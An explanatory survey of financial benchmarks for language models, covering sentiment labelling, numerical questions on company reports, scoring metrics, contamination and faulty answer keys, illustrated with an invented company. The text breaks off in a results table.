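# Financial benchmarks for language models: from language tasks to professional examinations to decision tasks

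## How financial benchmarks work and the three phases they are said to have passed through

A financial benchmark for language models is a fixed set of finance tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use the scores to compare models, and companies may look at them when deciding whether to buy or deploy one. A model may have to judge whether a news item is good or bad for a share, answer questions from accountancy examinations, trade in a simulated market, or write a valuation for a client. Several papers sort these tasks into three historical phases, in which tests of language came first, tests of knowledge followed, and tests of decisions are the current stage.

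### Models, tasks and answer keys

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt, which is the text a user enters. Suppose that Marlow Pumps, an invented company with 20 million shares, has told investors to expect a profit of €60 million for the year. On 3 March 2026 it issues an earnings warning, saying that two large customers have postponed orders and that profit will be nearer €40 million. An analyst gives a model a prompt containing the announcement and the question "Is this good or bad news for the shares?"

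The model can reply because of its pre-training. Yang, Xu and Qi (2024), in *Financial Knowledge Large Language Model*, give the training objective of the GPT family of models. A program first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) $t_1, \dots, t_n$. Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers inside it, to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}; \theta)$$

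The training objective rewards the model for assigning a high probability to each token that actually came next, given the tokens before it. After "profit will fall short of", for example, a model trained on thousands of company announcements will give "expectations" a much higher probability than "employees". But likely text about a company can still be false, which is one reason anyone who wants to use a model in finance has to test it.

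One question about Marlow is weak evidence of a model's ability, so a benchmark puts hundreds or thousands of questions to every model and scores all the answers by the same rule. The answer key is whatever determines which answer is right. For the analyst's question, the key might be the word "negative", because the people who annotated the announcement chose that label. The simplest scoring rule is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the key. Written answers need looser rules, since two good summaries of Marlow's announcement may have few words in common.

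Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular job. To prepare a model for announcements like Marlow's, a researcher would collect past announcements with their labels and adjust the parameters until the model reproduces those labels. *FinGPT* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2023) uses a template with three fields for such examples: an instruction, an input text and an answer. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives the instruction and the Marlow announcement with no solved examples of the task. Wang and colleagues test models both ways, leaving some tasks out of the training to use as the zero-shot test. A model that scores well after fine-tuning can learn the job from labelled examples, and one that scores well zero-shot can do it without them.

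An agent is a language model that works in several steps and can use tools such as search, files or a trading account. Given the Marlow question, an agent could look up the earlier forecast, open last year's accounts, recalculate the profit per share and place an order, using the result of each step in the next.

A model's training cutoff is the latest date covered by its training data. A model with a cutoff in December 2025 cannot have been trained on Marlow's warning, though a search tool could still retrieve it. If the cutoff is June 2026, the training data may include the warning, the press reports and the share price that followed. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Old material can cause it too, since an examination question that has been on the web since 2015 can contaminate any later model.

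### The three-phase account

Dou, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the three phases briefly in the related work section of *FinEval-KR*, a paper that proposes a way to measure a model's financial knowledge separately from its reasoning. They write that financial benchmarks have been "evolving through three main phases", in parallel with a wider move in model testing from single tasks towards general capabilities, and they give two examples for each phase.

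Financial benchmarks are said to have passed through three phases. Early ones applied general tasks from natural language processing (the handling of human language by computer) to finance. Examples are the FinGPT instruction benchmark and *CFBenchmark* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2023), which tests Chinese financial text processing. As tasks became more complex, the focus moved to specialised knowledge, as in *FinEval* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2023) and *FinTruthQA* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Contemporary benchmarks, such as *INVESTORBENCH* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) and *FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024), add complex decision-making tasks that require integrative reasoning, including market analysis and risk assessment.

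That is nearly the whole account, which takes up four sentences of one paragraph and leads into a complaint that existing tests mix knowledge with reasoning. Dou and colleagues don't give a rule for assigning a benchmark to a phase or count how many benchmarks of each kind appeared each year. The sketch is reasonable enough as background to their own proposal, but it is not a study of the field's history.

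Other papers use different divisions. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also begins with sentiment and names and goes on to knowledge, but it places FinBen among the knowledge tests and adds later groups for industrial skills and for agents. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists FinBen under reasoning and question answering. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) also has three stages (exploration, readiness and governance), but they describe how the financial industry adopted the models.

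FinBen can be placed in more than one phase because Xie and colleagues assembled it from 36 datasets covering 24 tasks, from picking out the names in a contract to trading shares. It is therefore better to classify individual tasks than whole benchmarks, and three properties are enough to classify a task.

### Three kinds of task

| Kind | What the model receives | What it must return | What settles the right answer |
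|---|---|---|---|
| Language task | A piece of financial text and an instruction | A label, a list of names or a short text | Annotators' labels or reference texts |
| Knowledge examination | A question, often with options, and any figures it needs | A choice or a worked result | The solution of an examiner or textbook |
| Decision task | Several sources, or tools for finding them | A trade, a risk finding, a valuation or a finished document | Later events or experts' criteria |

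In a language task, the model would receive the text of Marlow's warning and the question "Is the sentiment positive, neutral or negative?" Lei and colleagues define sentiment as the text's effect on the mood of the market, whatever the writer's attitude. They explain that news of staff cuts usually counts as positive because it signals lower costs. The right label for the warning would be "negative" even if Marlow's managers filled it with confidence in the future. A second question might ask the model to choose, from a list, the events that the text reports. The list in CFBenchmark includes earnings forecasts, which would cover Marlow's case.

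Three researchers from financial institutions annotated the texts for CFBenchmark, and Lei and colleagues kept only those on which all three agreed. The answer key therefore records how professionals read a text. If Marlow's shares had risen the next morning because investors had feared something worse, the label would be the same. A drawback of the filter is that it excludes announcements on which professional readers disagree.

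An examination turns the same event into a problem with one correct answer. For example, a company with 20 million shares cuts its profit forecast from €60 million to €40 million. If the shares continue to trade at 15 times expected earnings per share, what will one share cost: €20, €30, €40 or €45? Expected earnings fall to €2 per share, so the answer is 15 times €2, or €30. The model must interpret the ratio and do the arithmetic. It must also accept that the ratio stays at 15, which might not hold in a real market. Multiple-choice questions of this type make up the academic part of FinEval. Guo and colleagues collected 4,661 of them, covering 34 subjects, from mock examinations, certification papers and textbooks.

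A decision task might give the model Marlow's share prices for the past year, its latest reports and the news of 3 March, then ask whether to buy, sell or hold that evening. InvestorBench, by Li and colleagues, sets tasks of this kind for shares, cryptocurrencies and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares). One of the agent's modules turns the market data into a form that the model can process. Another stores older information in layers that fade at different speeds, so a quarterly report can be kept longer than a day's gossip. The model uses both to choose one of the three actions and gives its reasons. In a warm-up period the agent can see how the price changed from one day to the next, but in the test period it cannot see future prices. Those prices determine its profit or loss, so the answer key does not exist when the agent makes its decision.

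Other decisions can't be checked against a later event. If an employer asks for a note to clients that revises the valuation of Marlow, the answer key has to be a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts. For *FrontierFinance*, by Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), finance professionals defined the tasks, wrote the rubrics, graded the models and did the tasks themselves for comparison.

In FinProBench, a language model drafts the rubric's criteria from documents that practitioners have written. Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2, 3 or 5, and serious failures have negative weights. The score is the sum of the weights earned divided by the sum of all the positive weights. Suppose the Marlow rubric gives 1 point for the new profit figure, 2 for the new earnings per share and 3 for a valuation with its assumptions stated. A note that meets the first and third criteria scores 4 out of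 6. If it also assures clients that the dividend is safe, and the rubric deducts 3 points for that, the score drops to 1 out of 6.

These definitions do not sort the six examples of Dou and colleagues into the same three phases. FinGPT and CFBenchmark consist of language tasks, and InvestorBench consists of decision tasks. FinTruthQA is harder to place in the knowledge phase because it is a language task on a financial subject. It contains questions that investors put to Chinese companies on the stock exchanges' websites, together with the companies' replies. The model judges, among other things, how well a reply answers the question, on a scale from 1 to 3, and accounting students supplied the labels. If an investor asked Marlow when the postponed orders would resume and the company only thanked the investor for the interest, the right label would be 1. FinEval no longer fits neatly into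 its phase either, because the current version includes 616 agent questions as well as the examination papers.

Some tasks share features of more than one type. A question that requires a calculation from a company report comes with a text, as a language task does, but its correct answer is a number that a reader can check against the report. Predicting a company's bankruptcy from one row of accounting data resembles labelling, but later events determine the correct answer.

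### What a score can support

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 announcements correctly. That score measures its performance on those 100 announcements. Whether it is also evidence of an ability an employer could use depends first on how closely the task resembles the work.

An analyst who hears of Marlow's warning has to gather the evidence. Tong and colleagues describe the usual routine: collect figures from several sources, reconcile their definitions and reporting periods, arrange them in tables and only then calculate ratios. The examination question about Marlow, a paragraph with four options, came with nearly all of this work already done. *FinFIRST* (2026) raises a similar objection to many earlier financial benchmarks. They supply the relevant evidence or limit where it can be, so they cannot measure whether a model would have found it. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test built on the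 work of junior investment bankers, contrasts striking scores on isolated tasks with limited usefulness in professional settings. Narrow tests are still useful for some purposes. A firm that only wants to sort ten thousand announcements by tone is doing something very like a language task, so the score of 90 is directly relevant to it.

The key must also be right, and it can go wrong in different ways depending on the task. Annotators may misread an announcement. An examiner's solution may contain a mistake, so the model loses a mark for the correct answer. For the agent questions in FinEval, Guo and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, write the answers and finance experts review them, so the key's accuracy depends on how many errors the reviewers caught. Later prices accurately record what happened but can mislead about the quality of a decision. If a fire at a competitor's factory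 sends Marlow's shares up on 4 March, the agent that bought them was lucky. With rubrics, two graders may read a criterion differently. FinProBench therefore requires agreement between two independent graders of at least 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance.

Finally, the answer must not have been in the training data. FinEval draws on mock examinations that anyone can find online. The share-trading part of InvestorBench uses news from July 2020 to May 2021, and a model with a later cutoff may have learned how the share prices moved afterwards. In the Marlow case, a model with a cutoff in June 2026 that sells on the evening of 3 March gets the same score whether it judged the warning well or relied on a price fall in its training data. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a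 programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests models on data they could not have been trained on.

Contamination mostly makes high scores harder to interpret. Low scores can also mislead, because a model may fail for reasons unrelated to finance. If the correct answer is "negative" and the model writes "bad news for shareholders", a strict scoring program will mark the answer wrong. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues list the permitted answers in their zero-shot prompts.

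Even a sound score mainly shows how a model compares with others. Lin and colleagues separate benchmarking, which ranks models, from evaluation, which determines whether an agent meets a particular user's expectations. NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), describes automated benchmarks as a common measuring instrument that is useful where time or expertise is short but cannot meet every evaluation objective. A model with 90 correct labels did better on that test than one with 85, but whether 90 is good enough depends on what the ten errors would cost. A fund with a large holding in Marlow would want to know whether the model mislabeled the earnings warning.

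## Language tasks: sentiment, names and headlines

The tasks in the first phase predate the models that now perform them. In the early 2010s, finance researchers were already building programs that scanned company news for good and bad signals. Most of these programs counted words from lists of positive and negative terms. That works poorly in finance, where "profit" and "debt" can be good or bad news depending on whether they rose or fell. Better programs needed to learn from labelled sentences, but few public collections of them existed.

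### Financial PhraseBank

In *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013) introduced the collection now called Financial PhraseBank. Later papers usually date it to 2014, when the journal version appeared. The team downloaded English-language news about companies on the Helsinki stock exchange, chose 10,000 articles at random and drew about 5,000 sentences from them. Three researchers and 13 master's students at Aalto University's business school labelled the sentences, with five to eight people labelling each one. Most of the students were studying finance, accounting or economics.

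The annotators had to read each sentence as an investor would and decide whether the news might have a positive, negative or neutral influence on the share price. They could use only the information in the sentence, not anything else they knew about the company. Under these rules, a sentence that only states the year's profit is neutral, while "Profit fell by 33% from the third quarter" is negative.

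To measure agreement, Malo and colleagues gave all 16 annotators the same 150 sentences. On average, two annotators chose the same label 74.9% of the time. They agreed 98.7% of the time when separating positive sentences from negative ones, but only 75.2% when separating positive from neutral. Positive and neutral were harder to tell apart because of what Malo and colleagues call "company glitter", the cheerful language companies use to describe almost anything they do. One sentence about a shipping partnership mentioned a chance to update the fleet and improve efficiency, which a reader could reasonably take as good news or as padding.

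PhraseBank treats the majority label as the correct answer and comes in four overlapping subsets, defined by how many annotators agreed. All annotators agreed on 2,259 sentences. Requiring more than 75% agreement gives 3,448 sentences, more than 66% gives 4,211, and a simple majority gives 4,840. The choice of subset therefore affects how many borderline cases a model is tested on. About 60% of the sentences in every subset are neutral.

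### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is a poor measure when so many sentences are neutral. In a set of 100 sentences with roughly the PhraseBank mix, 60 are neutral, 28 positive and 12 negative. A program that always answers "neutral" would be 60% accurate on this set but would misclassify every positive and negative sentence.

Precision and recall deal with one label at a time. Suppose that a model marks 15 of the 100 sentences as negative and is right about 9 of them. Precision is the share of its "negative" labels that are correct, 9 out of 15. Recall is the share of the truly negative sentences that it found, 9 out of 12. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

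$$P = \frac{9}{15} = 0.60, \qquad R = \frac{9}{12} = 0.75, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't make up for very low recall with perfect precision. The results page of *FLaME*, a 2025 test suite, has an extreme case. On one classification task, the model QwQ-32B had an accuracy of 0.82 and a precision of 1.00. But it found only about one in a hundred of the sentences it was supposed to find, a recall of 0.01, so its F1 was 0.02.

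Researchers often combine the F1 values for the three labels into a single average, weighting each by how common its label is. The program that always answers "neutral" has an F1 of 0.75 on neutral sentences and zero on the others, so its weighted score is 0.60 × 0.75, or 0.45. This score is a useful baseline for some of the early results.

The choice of subset also affects the score. Malo and colleagues built a program that combined word lists with sentence structure. Its F1 on positive sentences was 0.74 in the unanimous subset and 0.59 in the simple-majority subset.

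### From datasets to suites

PhraseBank gives each sentence one label, but news can be good for one company and bad for another. If Marlow Pumps, the invented company from the previous section, loses an order to a competitor, the news is good for the competitor's shareholders. In the sentiment data from FiQA, a 2018 challenge on financial opinion and question answering, each label applies to a named target. The texts are news headlines and short social media posts, and sentiment is scored on a continuous scale.

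Shah, Chawla and colleagues (2022) combined PhraseBank and FiQA with other datasets in a suite called FLUE. The website for their paper, *When FLUE Meets FLANG*, lists five kinds of task: sentiment analysis, headline classification, named entity recognition (picking out the people, places and organisations in a text), finding the boundaries of structures in a document, and question answering. The headline task consists of yes-or-no questions about gold news, such as whether a headline reports a rise in the price. These are standard language-processing tasks applied to financial text.

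*BloombergGPT* (2023) compared a 50-billion-parameter model built by Bloomberg, the financial data company, with three general models on four FLUE tasks. Each prompt included a few solved examples. BloombergGPT scored 0.82 on headlines, 0.75 on FiQA, 0.61 on names and 0.51 on PhraseBank, and came first on all of them except names. Its PhraseBank score was still very weak. Answering "neutral" every time would score between 0.44 and 0.48, depending on which of PhraseBank's four subsets was used. The general models scored between 0.45 and 0.50, so their results gave almost no evidence that their answers depended on the sentences.

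The gap was much wider on Bloomberg's private collection of company news, where BloombergGPT scored 0.80 and the general models scored 0.14 to 0.21. Random guessing among three labels would score about 0.33, which suggests that the general models failed at something more basic than judging news, perhaps at giving answers in the required form.

Names raise a different problem because annotators must decide what counts as one. Bloomberg's researchers give an invented headline as an example, "Bloomberg: Mr. Musk adds new features to Twitter and comments on China". Annotators have to decide whether to include the news agency and whether "Mr." is part of the person's name. Suppose the answer key is Musk, Twitter and China, and the model answers Bloomberg, Mr. Musk, Twitter and China. Under exact matching, only two of its four answers are right, so precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57.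 A human reader might find nothing wrong with the model's list. Models lose some points on these tasks only because their answers don't follow the annotators' conventions.

The later suites kept this core. *PIXIU* (2023) combined a financial model called FinMA, a set of training instructions and a benchmark called FLARE. It criticised existing benchmarks for leaving out prediction, such as whether a share would rise, so FLARE covers that too, though most of its tasks were still familiar. *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* (2023) used four FLARE tasks to check whether extra financial training had worked: PhraseBank, FiQA, headlines and names.

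CFBenchmark applied the approach to longer Chinese texts. Lei and colleagues collected 3,917 texts from news and research reports, with average lengths of about 500 to 1,600 characters depending on the task. Five of the eight tasks are scored with F1: two ask the model to find companies and products, and three ask it to classify sectors, events and sentiment. In the other three, the model writes a summary, a risk alert or an investment suggestion. A program scores this writing by converting it and a reference text into lists of numbers and measuring how similar they are. This method rewards advice that resembles the reference, whether or not the advice is good, and two notes could score as quite similar when their main difference is that one says "buy" and the other "sell". Of the 22 models tested, no publicly available one reached a combined score of 0.6 for finding, classifying and writing.

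### Training for the test

FLUE, PIXIU and CFBenchmark each came from a team that also had a financial model to show, and in each case that model did well on the team's tests. *Is ChatGPT a Financial Expert?* (2023) reflects the view that was common at the time, that models designed for finance "generally perform better in financial tasks". The 2024 results for FinBen, the broad suite described earlier, complicate this view. Xie and colleagues compared FinMA, which has 7 billion parameters, with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4:

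| Dataset | Task | FinMA (F1) | GPT-4 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhraseBank | Sentiment of a sentence | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Headlines | Facts in headlines about gold | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| MultiFin | Topic of a financial text | 0.14 | 0.65 |

FinMA scores higher than GPT-4 in the first two rows, but the third makes it very hard to believe that this small specialist model understands financial text better. FinMA's developers had fine-tuned it on PIXIU's instruction data, and PhraseBank and the headlines were standard PIXIU tasks. Fine-tuning of this kind teaches a model which answers are allowed and how a particular group of annotators separates positive from neutral. GPT-4 had to infer that distinction from the prompt. FinMA's training did not carry over to sorting texts by topic in MultiFin, where LLaMA 2 7B-chat, a general model of the same size, did slightly better than FinMA, with 0.20.

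The comparison isn't well controlled, because GPT-4's PhraseBank score came from an earlier paper and the gap on MultiFin reflects differences in size as well as training. The table shows a similar gap on a dataset about merger rumours (0.14 against 0.79), but that row shares five non-zero scores with the row below it, which looks like a copying mistake.

The FinGPT benchmark offers better evidence because it changes the training and keeps the models the same. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six open models of about 7 billion parameters on sentiment data, and all six scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on PhraseBank. They then trained the same base models only on headlines, types of name and relations between companies, and tested them on sentiment. The scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.80, even though this version of the test left out the neutral sentences, which should make the task easier.

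The ranking also changed. MPT scored highest of the six models with sentiment training, at 0.87, but fell to 0.60 without it. ChatGLM2 rose from fourth place to first, losing only about five points. BLOOM and Qwen, which ranked lowest, often labeled negative sentences as positive. So a model's score after training on one task is a poor predictor of how it will do on another, which matters to a firm whose categories don't match any public dataset.

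Specialisation can even reduce performance. CFGPT, a version of InternLM-7B fine-tuned on Chinese financial data, scored 0.35 on the English PhraseBank in the FinBen table, compared with 0.69 for InternLM-7B itself.

### Weak models or weak methods

Matlin, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) argued in *Finance Language Model Evaluation (FLAME)* that gaps in earlier methods had created an "erroneous belief" that language models were much worse at these tasks than they were. They said that earlier suites had tested too few general-purpose models (by their count, none in FLUE and one in FLARE), used inconsistent procedures and often relied on a single measure.

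The FLaME suite tests 23 models on 20 datasets with no solved examples in the prompts. Each model first replies in its own words, then a second step uses another language model and pattern matching to extract the label from the reply. Models therefore no longer lose marks for explaining their answers at length.

Matlin and colleagues did not compare the old and new methods on the same models, so their argument rests partly on a list of missing features. But a comparison with the FinBen table supports it. Mixtral 8x7B, an open general model, scored 0.29 on PhraseBank in FinBen and 0.89 in FLaME. Matlin and colleagues used the version trained to follow instructions, which may explain part of the difference, but a gap of 0.60 is hard to attribute to the model's ability to read. FinGPT, a model fine-tuned for sentiment analysis, scored exactly 0.00 on PhraseBank in FinBen. Picking labels at random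 would have scored far higher, so the scoring program most likely could not use FinGPT's output.

The results for PhraseBank across these papers look like this:

| Evaluation | Model | Preparation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BloombergGPT* | BloombergGPT | Five solved examples in the prompt | 0.51 |
| Wang and colleagues | Six open models | Fine-tuning on sentiment | 0.81–0.87 |
| Xie and colleagues | FinMA | Fine-tuning on financial tasks | 0.88 |
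| Matlin and colleagues | DBRX (lowest) | None | 0.50 |
| Matlin and colleagues | GPT-4o | None | 0.93 |
| Matlin and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (highest) | None | 0.94 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the researchers used different test sentences and prompts, but the general trend is clear enough. In 2023 a general model needed fine-tuning to do this task well, and by 2025 several did it better with instructions alone. All the models in FLaME date from early 2025 or before, so 0.94 is best treated as a lower limit for models in late 2026.

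Some of the improvement may also come from contamination, since PhraseBank has been public for more than a decade. Nobody outside the companies that built the closed models can check this.

Even so, these tests showed that general models can reproduce the judgement of business-trained readers on single sentences, and that this no longer takes a specialist model or a large one. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, scored 0.940 on PhraseBank against 0.944 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the cost table published with *FLaME*, the PhraseBank run cost about 3 cents with Gemma and 72 cents with Claude. A firm that wants to sort millions of news items by tone will care more about that difference in cost than about the 0.004 difference in score.

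The result does not extend to every language task. In one FLaME dataset, models must choose the right accounting label for each number in a filing from a very long list, and the best F1 was 0.06. The best score for finding the causes and effects described in a text was 0.34. Matlin and colleagues also questioned an old standard dataset of names from loan agreements, which Bloomberg and others had used, because its categories were too crude.

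### From the right label to the meaning of the news

A model that labels sentiment correctly does not necessarily understand what the news means for a company. PhraseBank's instructions refer to the share price, which makes correct labels look like stronger evidence of that understanding than they are.

Suppose that Marlow Pumps earned €60 million last year and that, after its profit warning in March, investors expect €40 million this year. A news agency then reports, "Marlow's profit fell by a quarter to €45 million." An annotator who may use only that sentence will label it negative. But the profit is €5 million higher than investors expected, so the shares may well rise. A model that somehow took the March warning into account and answered "positive" would still be marked wrong, because the benchmark's answer is "negative".

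A sentence can also have a favourable tone when the news may be bad for the company. Malo and colleagues discuss the example "The acquisition of Sampo Bank makes strategic sense for DB". Acquisitions often destroy value for the buyer, and analysts tend to distrust such announcements until they know much more.

The right label also depends on the question. Bloomberg's private tests include one on whether news will change investors' long-term confidence in a company, and another on whether it reflects well on the company's environmental and social policies. If Marlow closed a profitable but polluting foundry, the same story could be negative on the first test and positive on the second. BloombergGPT scored 0.80 on the first test and 0.46 on the second.

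A model can therefore label a sentence correctly without understanding the company. Malo and colleagues ran into this limit when they had an annotator review 300 of their program's mistakes. The most common cause, present in 43% of them, was a need for more context. Another 27% involved a failure to recognise how significant an event was. Modern models know far more about companies than that program did, but they get no credit for using that knowledge on a test that confines the answer to one sentence. To judge Marlow's €45 million, a reader needs the March forecast and last year's accounts.

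## Numerical questions about company reports

To decide whether Marlow's profit of €45 million was good news, a reader had to look up two other figures and do a little arithmetic. Several benchmarks test this step by giving the model part of a company report and asking a question whose answer is usually a number. These tests fall between language tasks and knowledge examinations, because the model has to read a document and also know, for example, that operating margin is operating profit divided by revenue.

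### FinQA and its reasoning programs

For *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven finance professionals through a freelancing website to write questions about earnings reports. The reports came from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and dated from 1999 to 2019. Each professional saw one page at a time and could write up to two questions about it that required a calculation. *FinQA* contains 8,281 questions on 2,789 pages.

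For every question the professionals also wrote a reasoning program, a list of at most five operations that leads to the answer. There are ten permitted operations, including the four of basic arithmetic and the sum or average of a table row. Suppose a company's revenue rises from €80 million to €92 million, and the question asks for the percentage growth. The program is:

`subtract(92, 80), divide(#0, 80)`

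The first step gives 12. The symbol `#0` carries that result into the second step, which gives 12 ÷ 80 = 0.15, or 15%.

Chen and colleagues score models in two ways. Execution accuracy checks only the final number, while program accuracy checks whether the model's steps are mathematically equivalent to the professional's. If the company's profit also happened to rise by 15%, from 40 to 46, a model that read the profit row by mistake would pass the first check but not the second. However, program accuracy can reject a valid method that the professional didn't think of.

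About 59% of the programs have one step, and only 8% have three or more. Nearly half of the operations are divisions. The pages are also simpler than report pages in general, because Chen and colleagues excluded pages with more than one table and tables with more than 20 rows.

The best system of 2021 had an execution accuracy of only 61%, and 23% on programs of three or more steps. On a sample of 200 questions, two outside finance professionals averaged 91%, and crowd workers without financial training averaged 51%. The system's score rose only to 70% when it was given the correct facts from the page, so most of its failures came after the step of finding the figures.

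TAT-QA, also from 2021, has 16,552 questions on 2,757 combinations of table and text, according to *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026). Only some of the questions involve arithmetic, and *FinLLMs* (2024) extracted 5,167 that did. ConvFinQA (2022) builds on FinQA and arranges questions into conversations, so a question can depend on earlier ones. For example, a user might ask for this year's revenue, then last year's, then "by what percentage did it grow?" Islam, Kannappan and colleagues report in *FinanceBench* (2023) that ConvFinQA contains 3,892 conversations with 14,115 questions.

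### Three ways to write 15%

Many later evaluations of these datasets use exact match, which gives a mark only when the model's answer is identical to the answer key. For the revenue question, the result depends on how the key happens to store the number:

| Model's answer | Text must match "15%" | Text must match "0.15" | Program converts percentages, then compares numbers with 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
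| 15% | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 0.15 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 15.0 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

A model that gives any of these answers has probably done the right calculation. The answer 15.0 fails in every column, although a teacher who had asked for a percentage would accept it.

The 2024 results for FinBen suggest that this can decide a score. Xie and colleagues list GPT-4 at 0.63 on FinQA and 0.76 on ConvFinQA. Google's Gemini scores 0.43 on ConvFinQA but 0.00 on FinQA, and Mixtral scores 0.31 and 0.00. The two datasets draw on the same reports and kinds of calculation, so a model that can answer 43% of the questions in one is very unlikely to fail all 1,147 test questions in the other. Eight of the twelve models in the table score zero on FinQA.

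The most likely explanation for the zeros is the format of the answers, as with FinGPT's zero on PhraseBank. This is an inference, because Xie and colleagues don't explain the zeros when they discuss the question-answering results. They instead write that GPT-4 and Gemini lead on all of these datasets. GPT-4's scores also come from an earlier paper, so the two models may have been tested with different prompts or scoring rules.

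A test by Aiera, a company that uses language models to analyse transcripts and documents, makes the inference more plausible. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.0 on 100 questions from the copy of FinQA in PIXIU, the suite from which FinBen took some of its data. The logs showed that it had written paragraphs of explanation, and the prompt had included almost no instructions on the form of the answer. Aiera then asked for an explanation followed by a plain number with two decimal places, and scored only the number. On 91 questions that Aiera had checked by hand, Claude 3 Opus came first, Gemini 1.5 Pro second and GPT-4 Turbo third. Aiera did not test the older Gemini model in the FinBen table, but the GPT-4 Turbo result shows that a capable model can score zero on this dataset because of format alone.

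Exact match can also give written answers lower scores than human reviewers do. *Auditable by Construction* (2026) compares systems for retrieving passages from filings. One system scored 11% on FinanceBench by exact match and 30% by human review. The human score was higher because reviewers accepted paraphrases and partly correct answers, but they reviewed only 30 questions.

### Errors in the answer keys

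More lenient scoring doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. In Hugging Face's *finqa deepseek prompts*, a public copy of FinQA data, one question asks for a company's interest expense in 2009. The stated answer is 380, but the reasoning program gives 3.8. *FinQAPT* (2024) found other such mismatches, as well as questions that ask for a value when the key contains a percentage. Aiera complained that the dataset confuses "portion" with "proportion". If exports bring in €23 million of a company's €92 million revenue, the portion is €23 million and the proportion is 0.25, so a model that takes the word literally may be marked wrong.

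FinanceBench has a related problem. Tesseract Academy's audit of its public questions, *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026), compared the answers that the release stores in two places. In 15 of the 51 cases with comparable numbers, the numbers differed by a factor of exactly 100, as with 1.9% and 0.019. The page numbers for the evidence were also off by one for anyone who counted pages from 1, so a retrieval test that used them this way would have looked for the wrong page.

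*Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviewed 100 FinQA answers that had been marked wrong and attributed 7 of them to faults in the answer key or the question. Those 100 answers were all one system's errors, so the figure doesn't show how many keys are faulty. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) gives a better estimate because its annotators examined every question in several test sets. Two of these, CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA, are versions of FinQA and TAT-QA with solutions written as Python code. Of the 795 questions in CodeFinQA, 55 had wrong answers and 58 were ambiguous. Some ambiguous questions asked for "the range of" some figures, which could mean the lowest and highest values or the difference between them.

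Tang and colleagues then tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek before and after the repairs:

| Test set | Questions revised | DeepSeek-V3, before and after | DeepSeek-R1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 14.2% | 61.8% → 85.4% | 60.9% → 87.4% |
| CodeTAT-QA | 9.7% | 89.2% → 91.7% | 89.6% → 93.8% |

The scores rose even though the marking became stricter. The old rule for these sets accepted answers within 1% of the key, and the new one accepts only those within 0.2%. If revenue rises from 78 to 90, for example, the growth is 15.38%, and an answer of 15.3% passes the old rule but not the new one.

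The repaired questions alone cannot explain the gain on CodeFinQA. Revising 14.2% of the questions can add at most 14.2 points if the results on the others stay the same, but the two models gained 24 and 27 points. Tang and colleagues also specified the units, signs, percentage format and decimal places they wanted, which probably accounts for much of the rest. Before the changes, R1 looked no better than V3 on CodeFinQA, although its developers had trained it to reason at length before answering. Afterwards it was two points ahead, still a small lead on 795 questions.

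With a clean answer key, the simpler questions were nearly solved by early 2025. FinanceReasoning therefore adds 908 new problems, some of them much harder. In one, a hedge fund starts with 120 million dollars and grows by 35%, to 162 million. It first charges 2% of the final value, or 3.24 million, which leaves 158.76 million. It then charges 20% of the amount above a 5% minimum return. That threshold is 126 million, so the second fee is 20% of 32.76 million, or about 6.55 million. The investor's gain is 162 − 120 − 3.24 − 6.55, or about 32.21 million dollars.

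On the 238 hardest problems, OpenAI's o1 scored 89.1% when it wrote a program. GPT-4o scored 65.6% when it did the arithmetic in words and 83.6% when it wrote a program, so much of its weakness was in calculation. Tang and colleagues also examined 80 of R1's failures. Choosing the wrong formula caused 5% of the failures on easy problems and 35% on hard ones, while copying the wrong number from the material was fairly rare at every level of difficulty. These models date from early 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026, but their scores already left little room for improvement.

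### Finding the right page

The average input in FinQA is 688 tokens long and contains the answer. Analysts usually start with one or more whole filings, and FinanceBench tests this situation. Islam and colleagues collected 361 filings by 40 US companies, published between 2015 and 2023, and produced 10,231 questions with answers and supporting evidence. For 7,983 of these, two annotators extracted figures from financial statements, and a program used templates to turn them into questions such as "What is Boeing's FY2022 cost of goods sold (in USD millions)?" Annotators with finance backgrounds wrote another 1,323 for particular companies. The remaining 925 came from asking 25 standard analysts' questions about each of 37 companies.

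The researchers tested models on a sample of 150, with equal numbers of the three types, and graded every answer by hand. They accepted small rounding errors and answers in billions instead of millions. Some tests used a vector store, a database that splits documents into passages and returns those closest in meaning to the question. The results for GPT-4 Turbo were:

| What the model received with the question | Right | Wrong | No answer |
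|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 3% | 88% |
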